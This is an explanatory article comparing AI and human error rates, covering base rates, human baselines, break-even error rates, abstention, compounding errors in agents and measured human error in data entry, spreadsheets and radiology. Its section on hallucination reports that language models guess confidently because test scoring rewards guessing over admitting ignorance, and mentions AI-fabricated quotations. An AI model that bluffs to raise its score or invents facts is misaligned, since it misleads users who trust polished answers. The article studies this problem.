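# How accurate must AI be? Human error rates, machine error rates and the demand for perfection

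## What an accuracy figure tells you

The accuracy of an AI system is the share of cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. People have error rates too. Radiologists miss some tumours, typists mishear some words and drivers misjudge some gaps in traffic, and software that does the same work also makes mistakes. Hospitals, car regulators, courts and office managers have to decide how low the error rate must be before they let software do the job. A common complaint is that people demand far more accuracy from the software than they ever did from the people it would replace.

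*How accurate is accurate enough?* (Elmore, 2024) describes a company's demonstration of an AI tool for auditors at a technology conference in 2024. The tool processed thousands of due diligence documents (the papers that investigators go through before a deal), built an audit trail from them and answered questions about their content. It was 90 percent accurate, and the business managers who had to approve it were reluctant to sign off. Ryan Elmore, who works on data and AI at the consultancy Equal Experts, asked the presenters how accurate their human auditors were, and they had no clear answer.

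Elmore calls this a double standard, and it may well be one. But if nobody in the room knew how often the auditors were wrong, nobody could say that the tool was better than they were, or that the managers were wrong to hesitate. The 90 percent figure also doesn't show which documents the company tested, who decided the right answers, or whether the tool's mistakes were missed problems or false alarms.

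### Ten thousand scans

A system's errors can be false positives, where it flags something that is not there, or false negatives, where it misses something that is. A single error rate combines the two, so it doesn't show how many of each the system makes. The mix depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain what the system is looking for.

Suppose a system reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease (a base rate of 1 percent). It is right on 95 percent of the diseased scans and 95 percent of the healthy ones.

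| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| System clears the scan | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a system that is 95 percent accurate on both diseased and healthy scans reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show disease. It finds 95 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are real. A patient who hears that a "95 percent accurate" system has flagged their scan will probably think they are 95 percent likely to be ill, which is about six times the true figure. The system is working as specified, but healthy scans outnumber diseased ones 99 to 1, so a 5 percent error rate on healthy scans produces far more false alarms than real ones.

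The share of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of diseased cases that the system catches and *c* is the share of healthy cases that it clears. If the base rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, as it might in a clinic that sees only patients with symptoms, 68 percent of the same system's alarms are real.

A rule that labels every scan healthy would be right 9,900 times out of 10,000. Its accuracy would be 99 percent, four points higher than the system's, but it would find no disease.

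Equal accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose a human reader catches 70 of the 100 diseased scans and raises 470 false alarms. The reader makes 30 + 470 = 500 mistakes, as many as the system, so both are 95 percent accurate. But the reader misses 30 sick people, while the system misses 5.

Medical researchers usually report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. According to *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), both numbers vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. If a study's comparison group includes only healthy volunteers, its figures may not hold in a clinic.

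### Right according to whom

A system's accuracy is measured against a reference standard, which is a source of accepted answers such as an expert panel's verdict or a later biopsy. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and keep the term "gold standard" for one that is free of error. Most reference standards contain some error. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, allows for this by using an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true".

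In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2020) describes building vision systems to sort factory product defects into types such as scratches and dents. The human experts disagreed about whether a given mark was a scratch. In speech transcription, one person writes "um" where another writes "erm", and some recordings are too noisy for anyone to transcribe with confidence. If a model is tested against labels this unreliable, a score of 91 percent against a person's 90 may only mean that it is better at predicting the labellers' habits.

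The choice of test cases matters as much as the marking. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) separates two measures that evaluators commonly report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on one fixed set of test questions, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers nearly always want generalized accuracy, which is less certain. If the audit tool was right on 90 of 100 sampled documents, the usual 95 percent interval for its accuracy on similar documents is about 84 to 96 percent. With 900 right out of 1,000, it narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. When NIST tested 22 large language models, some pairs had clearly different benchmark accuracy on a set of hard science questions, but the agency could not tell them apart on generalized accuracy.

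NIST's analysis also found that models can be more consistent on one task than on another even when their average accuracy is similar. The models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. When asked the same question repeatedly, a model tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong on the table task, but its results varied more on the logic task. Consistency is much better for someone checking the work, because testing can show which questions the model gets wrong.

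### Better than which people

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task, under stated conditions. The presenters at Elmore's conference had none, which is common. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering, in which a model or a person answers a question about a picture. Fifty-two gave no human score, about 28 more gave a score without saying how many people were tested, and one of the 101 mentioned a time limit.

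Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 picture questions from ten existing tests, reduced each to two possible answers, and tested people on them under four conditions. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either before the picture or only after it. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then the question were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 81 percent when people saw the question first and had no time limit.

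Of twenty AI models that answered the same questions, thirteen beat people who had glimpsed the picture, but only six beat people who knew what to look for and could take their time. Seven models were therefore better or worse than humans depending on how the people were tested, a detail that most of the original papers leave out.

Kang and colleagues recommend the unhurried, question-first condition as the standard comparison because it is closest to how the models get the task, but they do not call it the limit of human ability. On one test that involves finding tiny objects in large photographs, their participants scored 61 percent even in that condition, against a published human score of 99 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the new study used a sample of the items and a different answer format. But the participants also could not zoom in, and the targets may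 have been too small to see on the screen. A radiologist who could not zoom in would also do badly, and a vendor who used that radiologist's score as the human baseline would make its model look better than it should.

### Three questions that get run together

Elmore's story mixes up three questions the managers could have asked: whether the tool is better than the auditors, whether it is good enough to use, and whether the people concerned will accept it. Any combination of yes and no answers is possible.

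Testing a machine and people on the same cases, with a decent baseline, can establish which is better, but someone still has to decide whether the machine is good enough. Ng imagines an X-ray system that outperforms radiologists on a test set and asks if this proves that a hospital should install it. "Hardly," Ng answers, because administrators also care about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions, and they can learn little about any of these from an average over the test set. Conversely, the scan-reading system above might be worse than a good radiologist and still be worth having, if its job is to pick out the 590 scans that a short-staffed department should read first.

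An accuracy threshold is the lowest accuracy at which someone is willing, or legally allowed, to use a system. Testing alone can't determine it. NIST's guidance says that people have to use judgment to set the precise values. A sensible value depends on how much harm each kind of error does and whether the system can hand the cases it is unsure of to a person. In practice, people can choose thresholds much less carefully. Elmore describes a second tool, built in an earlier job, that turned plain-English questions into database queries. It was right 82 percent of the time, but colleagues and clients had expected 90 to 95 percent, and one client's chief information officer asked about the fifth of queries it got wrong. Elmore replies that the analysts who wrote such queries by hand were slow and wrong at least as often, but gives no measured error rate for them and reports no calculation behind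 the 90 to 95 percent. Both sides were relying on impressions, which is a reason to measure human error rates.

Whether people accept an AI system is a matter of psychology, and good performance does not guarantee it. ICPAS (2026), the Illinois society of accountants, described an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted high-quality specialist advice that had AI support. The auditors who discounted it ended up less skeptical of their clients and accepted more aggressive estimates from management. The researchers attributed this partly to discomfort at the idea that digital expertise might outrank their own. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the broader pattern of preferring a human judge to an algorithm that does as well or better.

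People can also accept AI's answers more readily than its accuracy justifies. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), ordinary chatbot use encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct, and experts make this mistake too. It cites a reporter who covered AI and lost a job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

Auditing has changed since Elmore's conference, but opinion in the field is still split. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reported on a survey in which half of the finance leaders said that AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. This shows how clients judged their audits, but not how many errors the auditors or their software made.

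### Two positions

Some argue that people should use a machine once it matches or beats them at a task. The best argument for this is that people are harmed during the wait for a better one. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, told a symposium in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country held out for perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This projection depends on its assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to any task in which people keep making mistakes while the machine goes unused.

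Writers on everyday uses of AI, where less is at stake, make a similar case. McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, would compare a chatbot's essay with what most students at that level can write rather than with Shakespeare. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, answers the objection that AI gives different answers on different days. He says that if one security expert assesses the same target ten times over a few months, the results will also vary massively.

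The opposing position is that a machine should have to do much better than people before it takes over. Prejudice against machines could be one reason for that demand, but a more serious one is that equal error rates need not mean equal harm. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that societies have designed their safeguards for human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they repeat one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery. People also give warning of their mistakes. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know." Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are scattered across subjects, and that the models are just as confident when they are wrong. A reviewer therefore can't tell where to look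 and must check everything, and Axios notes that the checking can use up the hours that the tool saved.

Schneier and Sanders were writing about the models of January 2025, and their description can be tested on newer ones. Miessler's security expert answers the point about varying results but not the one about missing warning signs. Even so, the argument is a reason to measure the machine together with whoever checks it, and to hold the machine to a higher standard only where its errors are harder to catch, rather than to demand near-perfection everywhere.

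Suppose someone had measured the human auditors at Elmore's conference and found them 88 percent accurate on the same documents. On the first view the managers should have signed, but on the second they should have asked what kinds of errors the tool made in the 10 percent it got wrong, and whether the partner who reviews the file would have noticed them.

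## How to work out the accuracy a task needs

To decide whether 90 percent accuracy was enough, the managers at Elmore's conference needed to know how often the auditors were wrong, what a document costs to process with auditors and with AI, and how much damage a mistake does. With those numbers, anyone can calculate an accuracy threshold instead of guessing.

### The break-even error rate

Write *c* for the cost of handling one case, *e* for the error rate and *L* for the average loss when a case goes wrong. Over many cases, each one costs *c* + *eL* on average. With m for the machine and h for humans, the machine is the cheaper choice when

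*c*ₘ + *e*ₘ*L*ₘ < *c*ₕ + *e*ₕ*L*ₕ

Solving for *e*ₘ gives the break-even error rate, the machine error rate at which both options cost the same:

*e*ₘ = (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ + *e*ₕ*L*ₕ) / *L*ₘ

Suppose people cost $2 a case and get 4 percent wrong, while a machine costs $0.05 a case and gets 5 percent wrong, and an error does the same damage whoever makes it. Over 100 cases, the machine saves $195 and makes one extra mistake. It is therefore cheaper overall as long as a mistake costs less than $195.

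| Loss per error | People, cost per case | Machine, cost per case | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.40 | $0.55 | 23.5% |
| $100 | $6.00 | $5.05 | 5.95% |
| $195 | $9.80 | $9.80 | 5.0% |
| $1,000 | $42.00 | $50.05 | 4.2% |
| $10,000 | $402.00 | $500.05 | 4.02% |

As mistakes get more expensive, the break-even error rate falls towards the human rate of 4 percent, but never below it. High stakes alone can therefore justify requiring a machine to match people, but requiring it to beat them needs a further reason, such as the machine costing more to run than the people do, or its mistakes doing more damage than theirs.

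A short task can realistically cost five cents to run. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kind of task that researchers pay online participants to do. The best models were right 82.5 percent of the time for under $0.25 a task, and a cheaper one was right 78 percent of the time for $0.03. We can use the same arithmetic to choose between models. The better models cost at most 22 cents more per task and make 4.5 fewer errors per 100 tasks, so they are worth the extra money once an error costs about $5. Zellinger and Thomson (*Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025) made a similar comparison on difficult mathematics questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth their higher price when a mistake cost more than one cent. If each minute of waiting also cost $10, they were worth it only when a mistake cost more than $10.

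The running cost is often the smallest part of *c*ₘ, though. If checking each answer takes a person half as long as handling the case themselves, the machine costs $1.05 a case. Unless the checking catches some errors, the machine is worth using only if a mistake costs less than $95.

### When a machine's mistake costs more

The co-owner of a software company that had tried several customer-service bots guessed that a bot might need an error rate of 0.01 percent to beat a person who is wrong 1 percent of the time. If handling costs are the same for both, this is a claim about *L*, because 0.01 percent is the break-even rate only if a bot's mistake costs 100 times as much as a person's.

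Bots are cheaper to run, however, which loosens the requirement. If a person's mistake costs the company $20 in goodwill and a second call, then with the handling costs from the example above, the person costs $2.20 per conversation, including mistakes. If a bot's mistake costs 100 times as much, or $2,000, the break-even error rate is 0.11 percent, about ten times the guess of 0.01 percent. The break-even rate would fall to 0.01 percent only if a bot's mistake cost $21,500, more than a thousand times what the person's does. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the bot could be wrong 11 percent of the time and still break even.

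A ratio of 100 is possible. If 99 of every 100 bot mistakes cost $20 and the other costs $200,000, because the bot gave dangerous advice or made a promise that a court enforced, the average is about $2,000. Customers may also punish a bot more harshly than a person, though experiments would need to test this, and the law may treat the two differently. A human agent can also limit the damage by correcting a mistake on the spot when a caller sounds confused.

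A human agent who misremembers the refund policy misleads only their own callers, while a bot that gets the policy wrong misleads everyone who asks about it. The error rate already counts each of those conversations, so repetition raises *L* only if the harm grows faster than the number of people affected, for instance when a thousand identical mistakes bring a lawsuit that ten would not. Repeated mistakes are also easier to fix, since one correction stops them all.

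*L* also depends on the mix of false positives and false negatives, which rarely cost the same.

If a few disastrous errors account for most of the loss, it is usually easier to keep the bot out of the conversations where they happen than to push its overall error rate down to 0.01 percent.

### Letting the machine pass

Abstention means that a system passes its low-confidence cases to a person instead of answering them. Suppose the machine from the first example costs $0.05 a case to run, refers its hardest 20 percent of cases and gets 1 percent of the rest wrong, and that each error costs $1,000. Having people handle the referred cases adds 0.2 × ($2 + 0.04 × $1,000) = $8.40 to the average cost, and the machine's errors on the rest add 0.8 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $8. The total is $16.45 a case, compared with $42 for people alone and $50.05 for the machine alone.

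The machine would still get 5 percent of cases wrong if it had to answer everything, with most of its errors in the hard fifth, where it would be wrong 21 percent of the time. The saving comes from its ability to identify those cases. If it referred a random fifth instead, the cost would be $48.45, more than using people for everything.

The $16.45 also holds only if people still get just 4 percent of the referred cases wrong. A scan too blurred for the machine may well be too blurred for the radiologist. If people get 10 percent of the referred cases wrong, the cost rises to $28.45, and at about 17 percent the split no longer saves money over using people alone. Anyone who plans to split work this way should measure people's error rate on the referred cases, because their error rate over all cases may be much lower.

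The rule for when to abstain dates from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that under this rule a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of passing the case on. In the example, passing a case on costs $42, made up of $2 for the person and $40 for the person's expected mistakes. An error costs $1,000, so the machine should answer when its chance of being wrong is below 4.2 percent. This is the break-even rate applied to a single case. If an error costs $10, passing a case on costs $2.40, and the machine should answer unless its chance of being wrong is above 24 percent.

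*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's estimates of its own chance of error are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each category of answer. In tests on classifying remote-sensing images, these thresholds did better than Chow's single threshold.

Banks were buying machines on these terms in the 1990s. One bank considered an automatic check reader economical once it could read half the checks with less than 1 percent error and send the rest to human operators. The engineers wrote the target as 50 percent correct, 49 percent rejected and 1 percent misread. The 1 percent is a share of all checks, so the machine could misread about 2 percent of the checks it accepted. If an error-free operator cost 10 cents a check, a reader that just met the target would save an average of about 5 cents a check. Those savings would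 exceed the losses from misreads as long as each misread cost the bank less than about $5.

One of the first systems to meet the target went into use in American banks in June 1996 and was soon reading millions of checks a day. On 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82 percent correctly, rejected 17 percent and misread 1 percent. The previous version had read 68 percent correctly, rejected 31 percent and also misread 1 percent, so the improvement was that operators had fewer checks to read. Elmore's query tool was also right 82 percent of the time, but its users balked. The check reader sent nearly all of the remaining 18 percent to an operator, while the query tool gave its users wrong answers.

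### Why language models guess

Language models often hallucinate, confidently stating a plausible falsehood when they should say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a date, and no chance if it admits ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

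Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* expects to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering, which is above zero only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure if the penalty is 1, more than 75 percent sure if it is 3, and more than 90 percent sure if it is 9. This is Chow's rule, with "I don't know" taking the place of the human operator.

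OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of obscure facts.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer reverses the ranking. If each wrong answer lost a full point, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

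Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself stop it from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

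Kalai and colleagues make a good case that accuracy scoring favors guessing, but they don't show how much of models' guessing it causes. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions, so a model has to estimate the stakes. Penalties for wrong answers have become more common since their first paper. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses, and Artificial Analysis had scored 86 models on an updated version by October 2026. But a fixed penalty suits only users for whom a wrong answer does that much harm, so buyers still need to ask for each model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and apply their own penalty.

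### Twenty steps in a row

A small difference in accuracy matters more when an AI system works as an agent, as many now do, and carries out a long series of actions such as editing files or sending requests to other software. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all twenty succeed 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. *What Difference Does 99% Accuracy Make Over 95%?*, an opinion piece in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, concludes "Not Much" because most users can't tell the two apart, which may be fair for single answers.

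The same formula shows how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing without an error drops below half. The limit is 13 steps at 95 percent accuracy per step, 68 at 99 percent and 692 at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that small gains in accuracy per step, which look trivial on a test of single questions, greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

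Real errors are not independent. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, had 19 models carry out chains of up to twenty linked jobs that involved requests to simulated online services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9 percent of the jobs when it did them singly, which predicts about 35 percent success on a chain of twenty if errors were independent, but its actual success rate was 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a chain could pass even if the agent had failed an intermediate job that nothing later relied on. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in one simulated service tends to succeed at the later ones too.

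Errors also cluster within a run. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent doing software work gets 3.0 percent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. If only the previous step matters, the agent gets about 5 percent of steps wrong in the long run. If errors were independent, that rate would leave 37 percent of twenty-step runs free of errors. The agent's chance of a clean run is instead 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, because its mistakes are concentrated in runs that have already gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes the same pattern in practice, with runs that tend to be either fine or badly derailed.

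*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that long runs may fail faster than a constant error rate predicts, because agents seldom notice and undo an early mistake. The formula that assumes independent errors gives a reasonable first guess for an untested task, but it can't replace running the whole task many times and counting the failures.

Checking each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and a check after each step catches 80 percent of mistakes, never rejects correct work, and sends the agent back to redo the step. About 1 percent of accepted steps are still wrong, so a twenty-step task succeeds 81 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, and takes 21 steps of work on average. If the same check happened only at the end and sent the agent back to the beginning, 74 percent of finished tasks would be right,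 and each would take 41 steps on average. An end check may also catch fewer than 80 percent of mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1 percent of failed runs, so a reviewer who read only that step would have passed them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers.

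*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in more than a million moves without an error. The system treated each move as a separate question and checked it by taking a vote among several answers. Few office tasks split so neatly into small questions with one right answer each, but the result shows that a long chain of steps can be reliable.

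### When the checker makes the same mistake

Having several models vote reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on 0.7 percent of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 5 percent of the time. When half of each model's errors are shared by all three, the vote is wrong 2.7 percent of the time, and adding more such models cannot bring that below 2.5 percent.

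The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of how often real models make the same error twice. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 28 percent of questions to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 44 to 14 percent for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5 they fell only from 30 to 20 percent, so about two thirds of its errors remained. The check also removed some right answers, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent.

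A second opinion from the same model is useful, but a buyer can't find the combined error rate by multiplying the two rates, because both answers may be wrong on the same cases. A different model, a database lookup or a person is more likely to fail on different cases.

### When the checker is a person

A person who checks a machine may simply go along with it, a habit known as automation bias. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI adviser must be if nurses sometimes follow it when it is wrong. The basic model has one equation:

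error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

In the model, reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the machine's advice. It rises with the machine's accuracy and the task's difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience. For novices on complex tasks, the machine must be at least 89.4 percent accurate to keep errors below 10 percent, and at least 77.9 percent to keep them below 20 percent. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the corresponding figures are 80.6 and 53.9 percent.

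The simulation contains no data from nurses. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine data points from experiments in which 3,502 online workers used a computer's predictions to guess who would want a second date after a speed-dating event. Tajima took the effects of experience and difficulty from theory and chose their sizes. The headline threshold depends very little on these inputs, because simulated novices follow the machine about 94 percent of the time on complex tasks. Their error rate is therefore almost the same as the machine's, and keeping it under 10 percent requires a machine that is right about 90 percent of the time.

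The basic equation assumes that a nurse who overrules the machine is always right. Tajima's second version of the model drops that assumption by adding a term for the nurse's own mistakes, (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy). Experienced nurses on simple tasks overrule the machine most often. If they are right 80 percent of the time on their own, the team is wrong at least 8.6 percent of the time even with a perfect machine. If they are right 70 percent of the time or less, no machine can bring the team's error rate below 10 percent. In this situation a hospital would do better to reduce the nurses' mistakes than to keep demanding a more accurate machine.

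Tajima also varied how often nurses catch bad advice. In the most favorable version, the machine accuracy needed to keep novices' error rate on complex tasks under 20 percent drops from 77.9 to 51.6 percent. No other change to the model lowered that threshold as much, which suggests measuring how often staff catch wrong advice before arguing about a few points of machine accuracy. A hospital can't use the model to decide whether to aim for an error rate of 10 or 20 percent, because that depends on the consequences of the errors.

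### Numbers the formulas cannot supply

The loss from an error is hard to price. Zellinger and Thomson tried to do it for medical diagnosis, using malpractice data. They took an average payout of $500,000 and estimated that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error, though the same passage puts the figure at about $1,000. With the handling costs used above and people who err on 4 percent of cases, a machine that errs on 4.4 percent is cheaper than people at $333 an error and more expensive at $1,000. Both figures count only the cost of lawsuits, so they leave out harm to patients who never sue. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the same across a wide range. If the best choice does change, the buyer learns which price to investigate.

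Error rates are easier to measure than losses, but measuring them accurately takes many cases. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a 4 percent error rate from a 5 percent one, a tester needs roughly 6,700 cases each from the people and the machine, or somewhat fewer if both work on the same cases. When a mistake costs $1,000, the whole saving in handling costs makes up for only about 0.2 percentage points of lost accuracy, and detecting a gap that small takes around 160,000 cases from each.

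A wrong guess at the staff's error rate can reverse the formula's result. If each error costs $1,000, a machine with a 5 percent error rate costs more than staff with a 4 percent error rate but less than staff with a 5 percent error rate.

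## How often people get cognitive work wrong

Measured error rates for ordinary mental work run from about one in 700 to about one in three. Some of the spread comes from the difficulty of the work, since copying a number is easier than reading a scan. Much of it comes from what the researchers counted as an error and how they looked for it, so a rate means little without those details.

### Copying data and finding it

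People are very accurate when they only have to type what is in front of them. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 that checked medical research databases for errors. The error rate was 0.29 percent of fields when one person typed in the data, and 0.14 percent when two people typed the same data and a third settled any differences.

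If the two typists' mistakes were independent, both would get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields, but the measured error rate with two typists is about one in 700. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, a gap that large suggests that a second typist can't fix most of the remaining errors, such as those caused by a wrong or illegible entry on the paper form.

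Error rates rise sharply when people have to find the information first. In medical record abstraction, someone reads a patient's notes and fills in a study form. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57 percent of fields, with individual studies ranging from 0.7 to 27.8 percent. The layout of the source probably explains part of that range. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, staff copied 1,100 data points from lung-function reports, entering each value twice, and made six errors, five of them typos.

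Extracting data from journal articles is even harder. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that one person working alone gets about 30 percent of items wrong, whatever their experience. That estimate counts "any small discrepancy from the reference standard" as an error, a much stricter test than most offices would apply. Garza and colleagues note that the rules for counting errors can alone change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

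### Errors per field and errors per form

A low error rate per field can leave many forms with a mistake, just as a low error rate per step makes many twenty-step tasks fail. If errors are independent, a 1 percent error rate leaves a mistake in 26 percent of thirty-field forms. That share is 8 percent at the single typist's error rate of 0.29 percent and 87 percent at the record abstractor's 6.57 percent.

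Errors cluster on forms, as they do in agents' runs, so this calculation overstates the number of forms with errors. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error rates per field and per record for four research sites where staff entered all data twice. At one site, 1.54 percent of fields and 44 percent of records had errors, and the records with errors averaged 35 each. Each person's record had about 1,000 fields, so if errors were independent, practically every record would have had at least one. At another site, 0.015 percent of fields and 8 percent of records had errors. The highest per-field rate at the four sites was more than 100 times the lowest, although all four worked on the same study.

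The 90 percent accuracy of Elmore's audit tool could also be a rate per fact or per document. If the tool got 90 percent of facts right, it did slightly worse than the average person abstracting medical records, who gets 6.57 percent wrong. If it got 90 percent of documents entirely right, it did better than that person would on any document with two or more facts to find, since that person would make at least one error in about 13 percent of two-fact documents.

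### Spreadsheets and code

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. Across 14 laboratory studies summarized in Panko (2016), *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, 967 people who built spreadsheets on their own got an average of 3.9 percent of cells wrong. Programmers do about as well. Four large sets of industrial code inspections found errors in between 1.9 and 3.7 percent of lines.

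Spreadsheet totals often depend on long chains of cells. At an error rate of 3.9 percent per cell, a chain of 25 cells has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. Auditors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94 percent of them, though that figure doesn't show how large the errors were.

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether the laboratory rates apply to real offices, where no researcher has watched people closely enough to see them make mistakes. Field audits examine spreadsheets in actual use, but Powell (2008) points out that the auditor doesn't know how many errors a spreadsheet contains, so nobody can tell how many the audit missed.

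In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people looked for errors in spreadsheets that the researchers already knew about, and found an average of 60 percent of them. In one experiment, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. None of them found all 14, and each of the seven hardest was found by fewer than 40 percent of them. A single inspector reading software code catches only 20 to 40 percent of the errors.

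Audits of three of the 85 working spreadsheets found per-cell error rates of 1.2 to 2.5 percent. If those inspectors also found 60 percent of the errors, the true rates were between 2 and 4.2 percent, close to the laboratory average. Their methods were unusually thorough, so they may have found more than 60 percent.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. In one experiment Panko describes, participants had to price a wall built by crews of two working three eight-hour days. Many left out the crew size, the number of days or the number of hours, and omissions made up 53 percent of all errors. In another experiment, 44 percent of the spreadsheets contained an error other than an omission, and 63 percent contained an error of any kind.

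Experience helps less than most people expect. Panko reports that novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced workers, and that error rates hardly improve after the first six months or so. In one study, people with more spreadsheet experience searched for errors faster but found no more of them.

### Reading X-rays

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) cite human error rates in radiology of 3 to 6 percent for general X-rays and 10 to 14 percent for deciding whether a knee shows osteoarthritis. The figures appear in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, an article built around a poll of hospital staff.

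In *Variation between experienced observers in the interpretation of accident and emergency radiographs* (Robinson, 1999), three experienced radiologists separately read 402 X-rays of emergency patients and classed each as normal, significantly abnormal or insignificantly abnormal. All three agreed on 74 percent of bone X-rays, 61 percent of chest X-rays and 51 percent of abdominal X-rays. On 10 to 12 percent of X-rays, at least one radiologist saw a relevant abnormality where another saw nothing wrong.

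Robinson estimated each reader's error rate from how often the three readers seriously disagreed. As a rough check, if one of the three is wrong in each serious disagreement, and each is equally likely to be wrong, an 11 percent disagreement rate means that each reader is wrong on just under 4 percent of films. This method can't detect a fracture that all three missed. *Radiological Findings of Chest X-Rays During the Hajj Seasons 1444–1445 H/2023–2024 G* (2025) found a similar rate, with peer reviewers disagreeing with the original reading on 5.8 percent of 1,877 chest X-rays.

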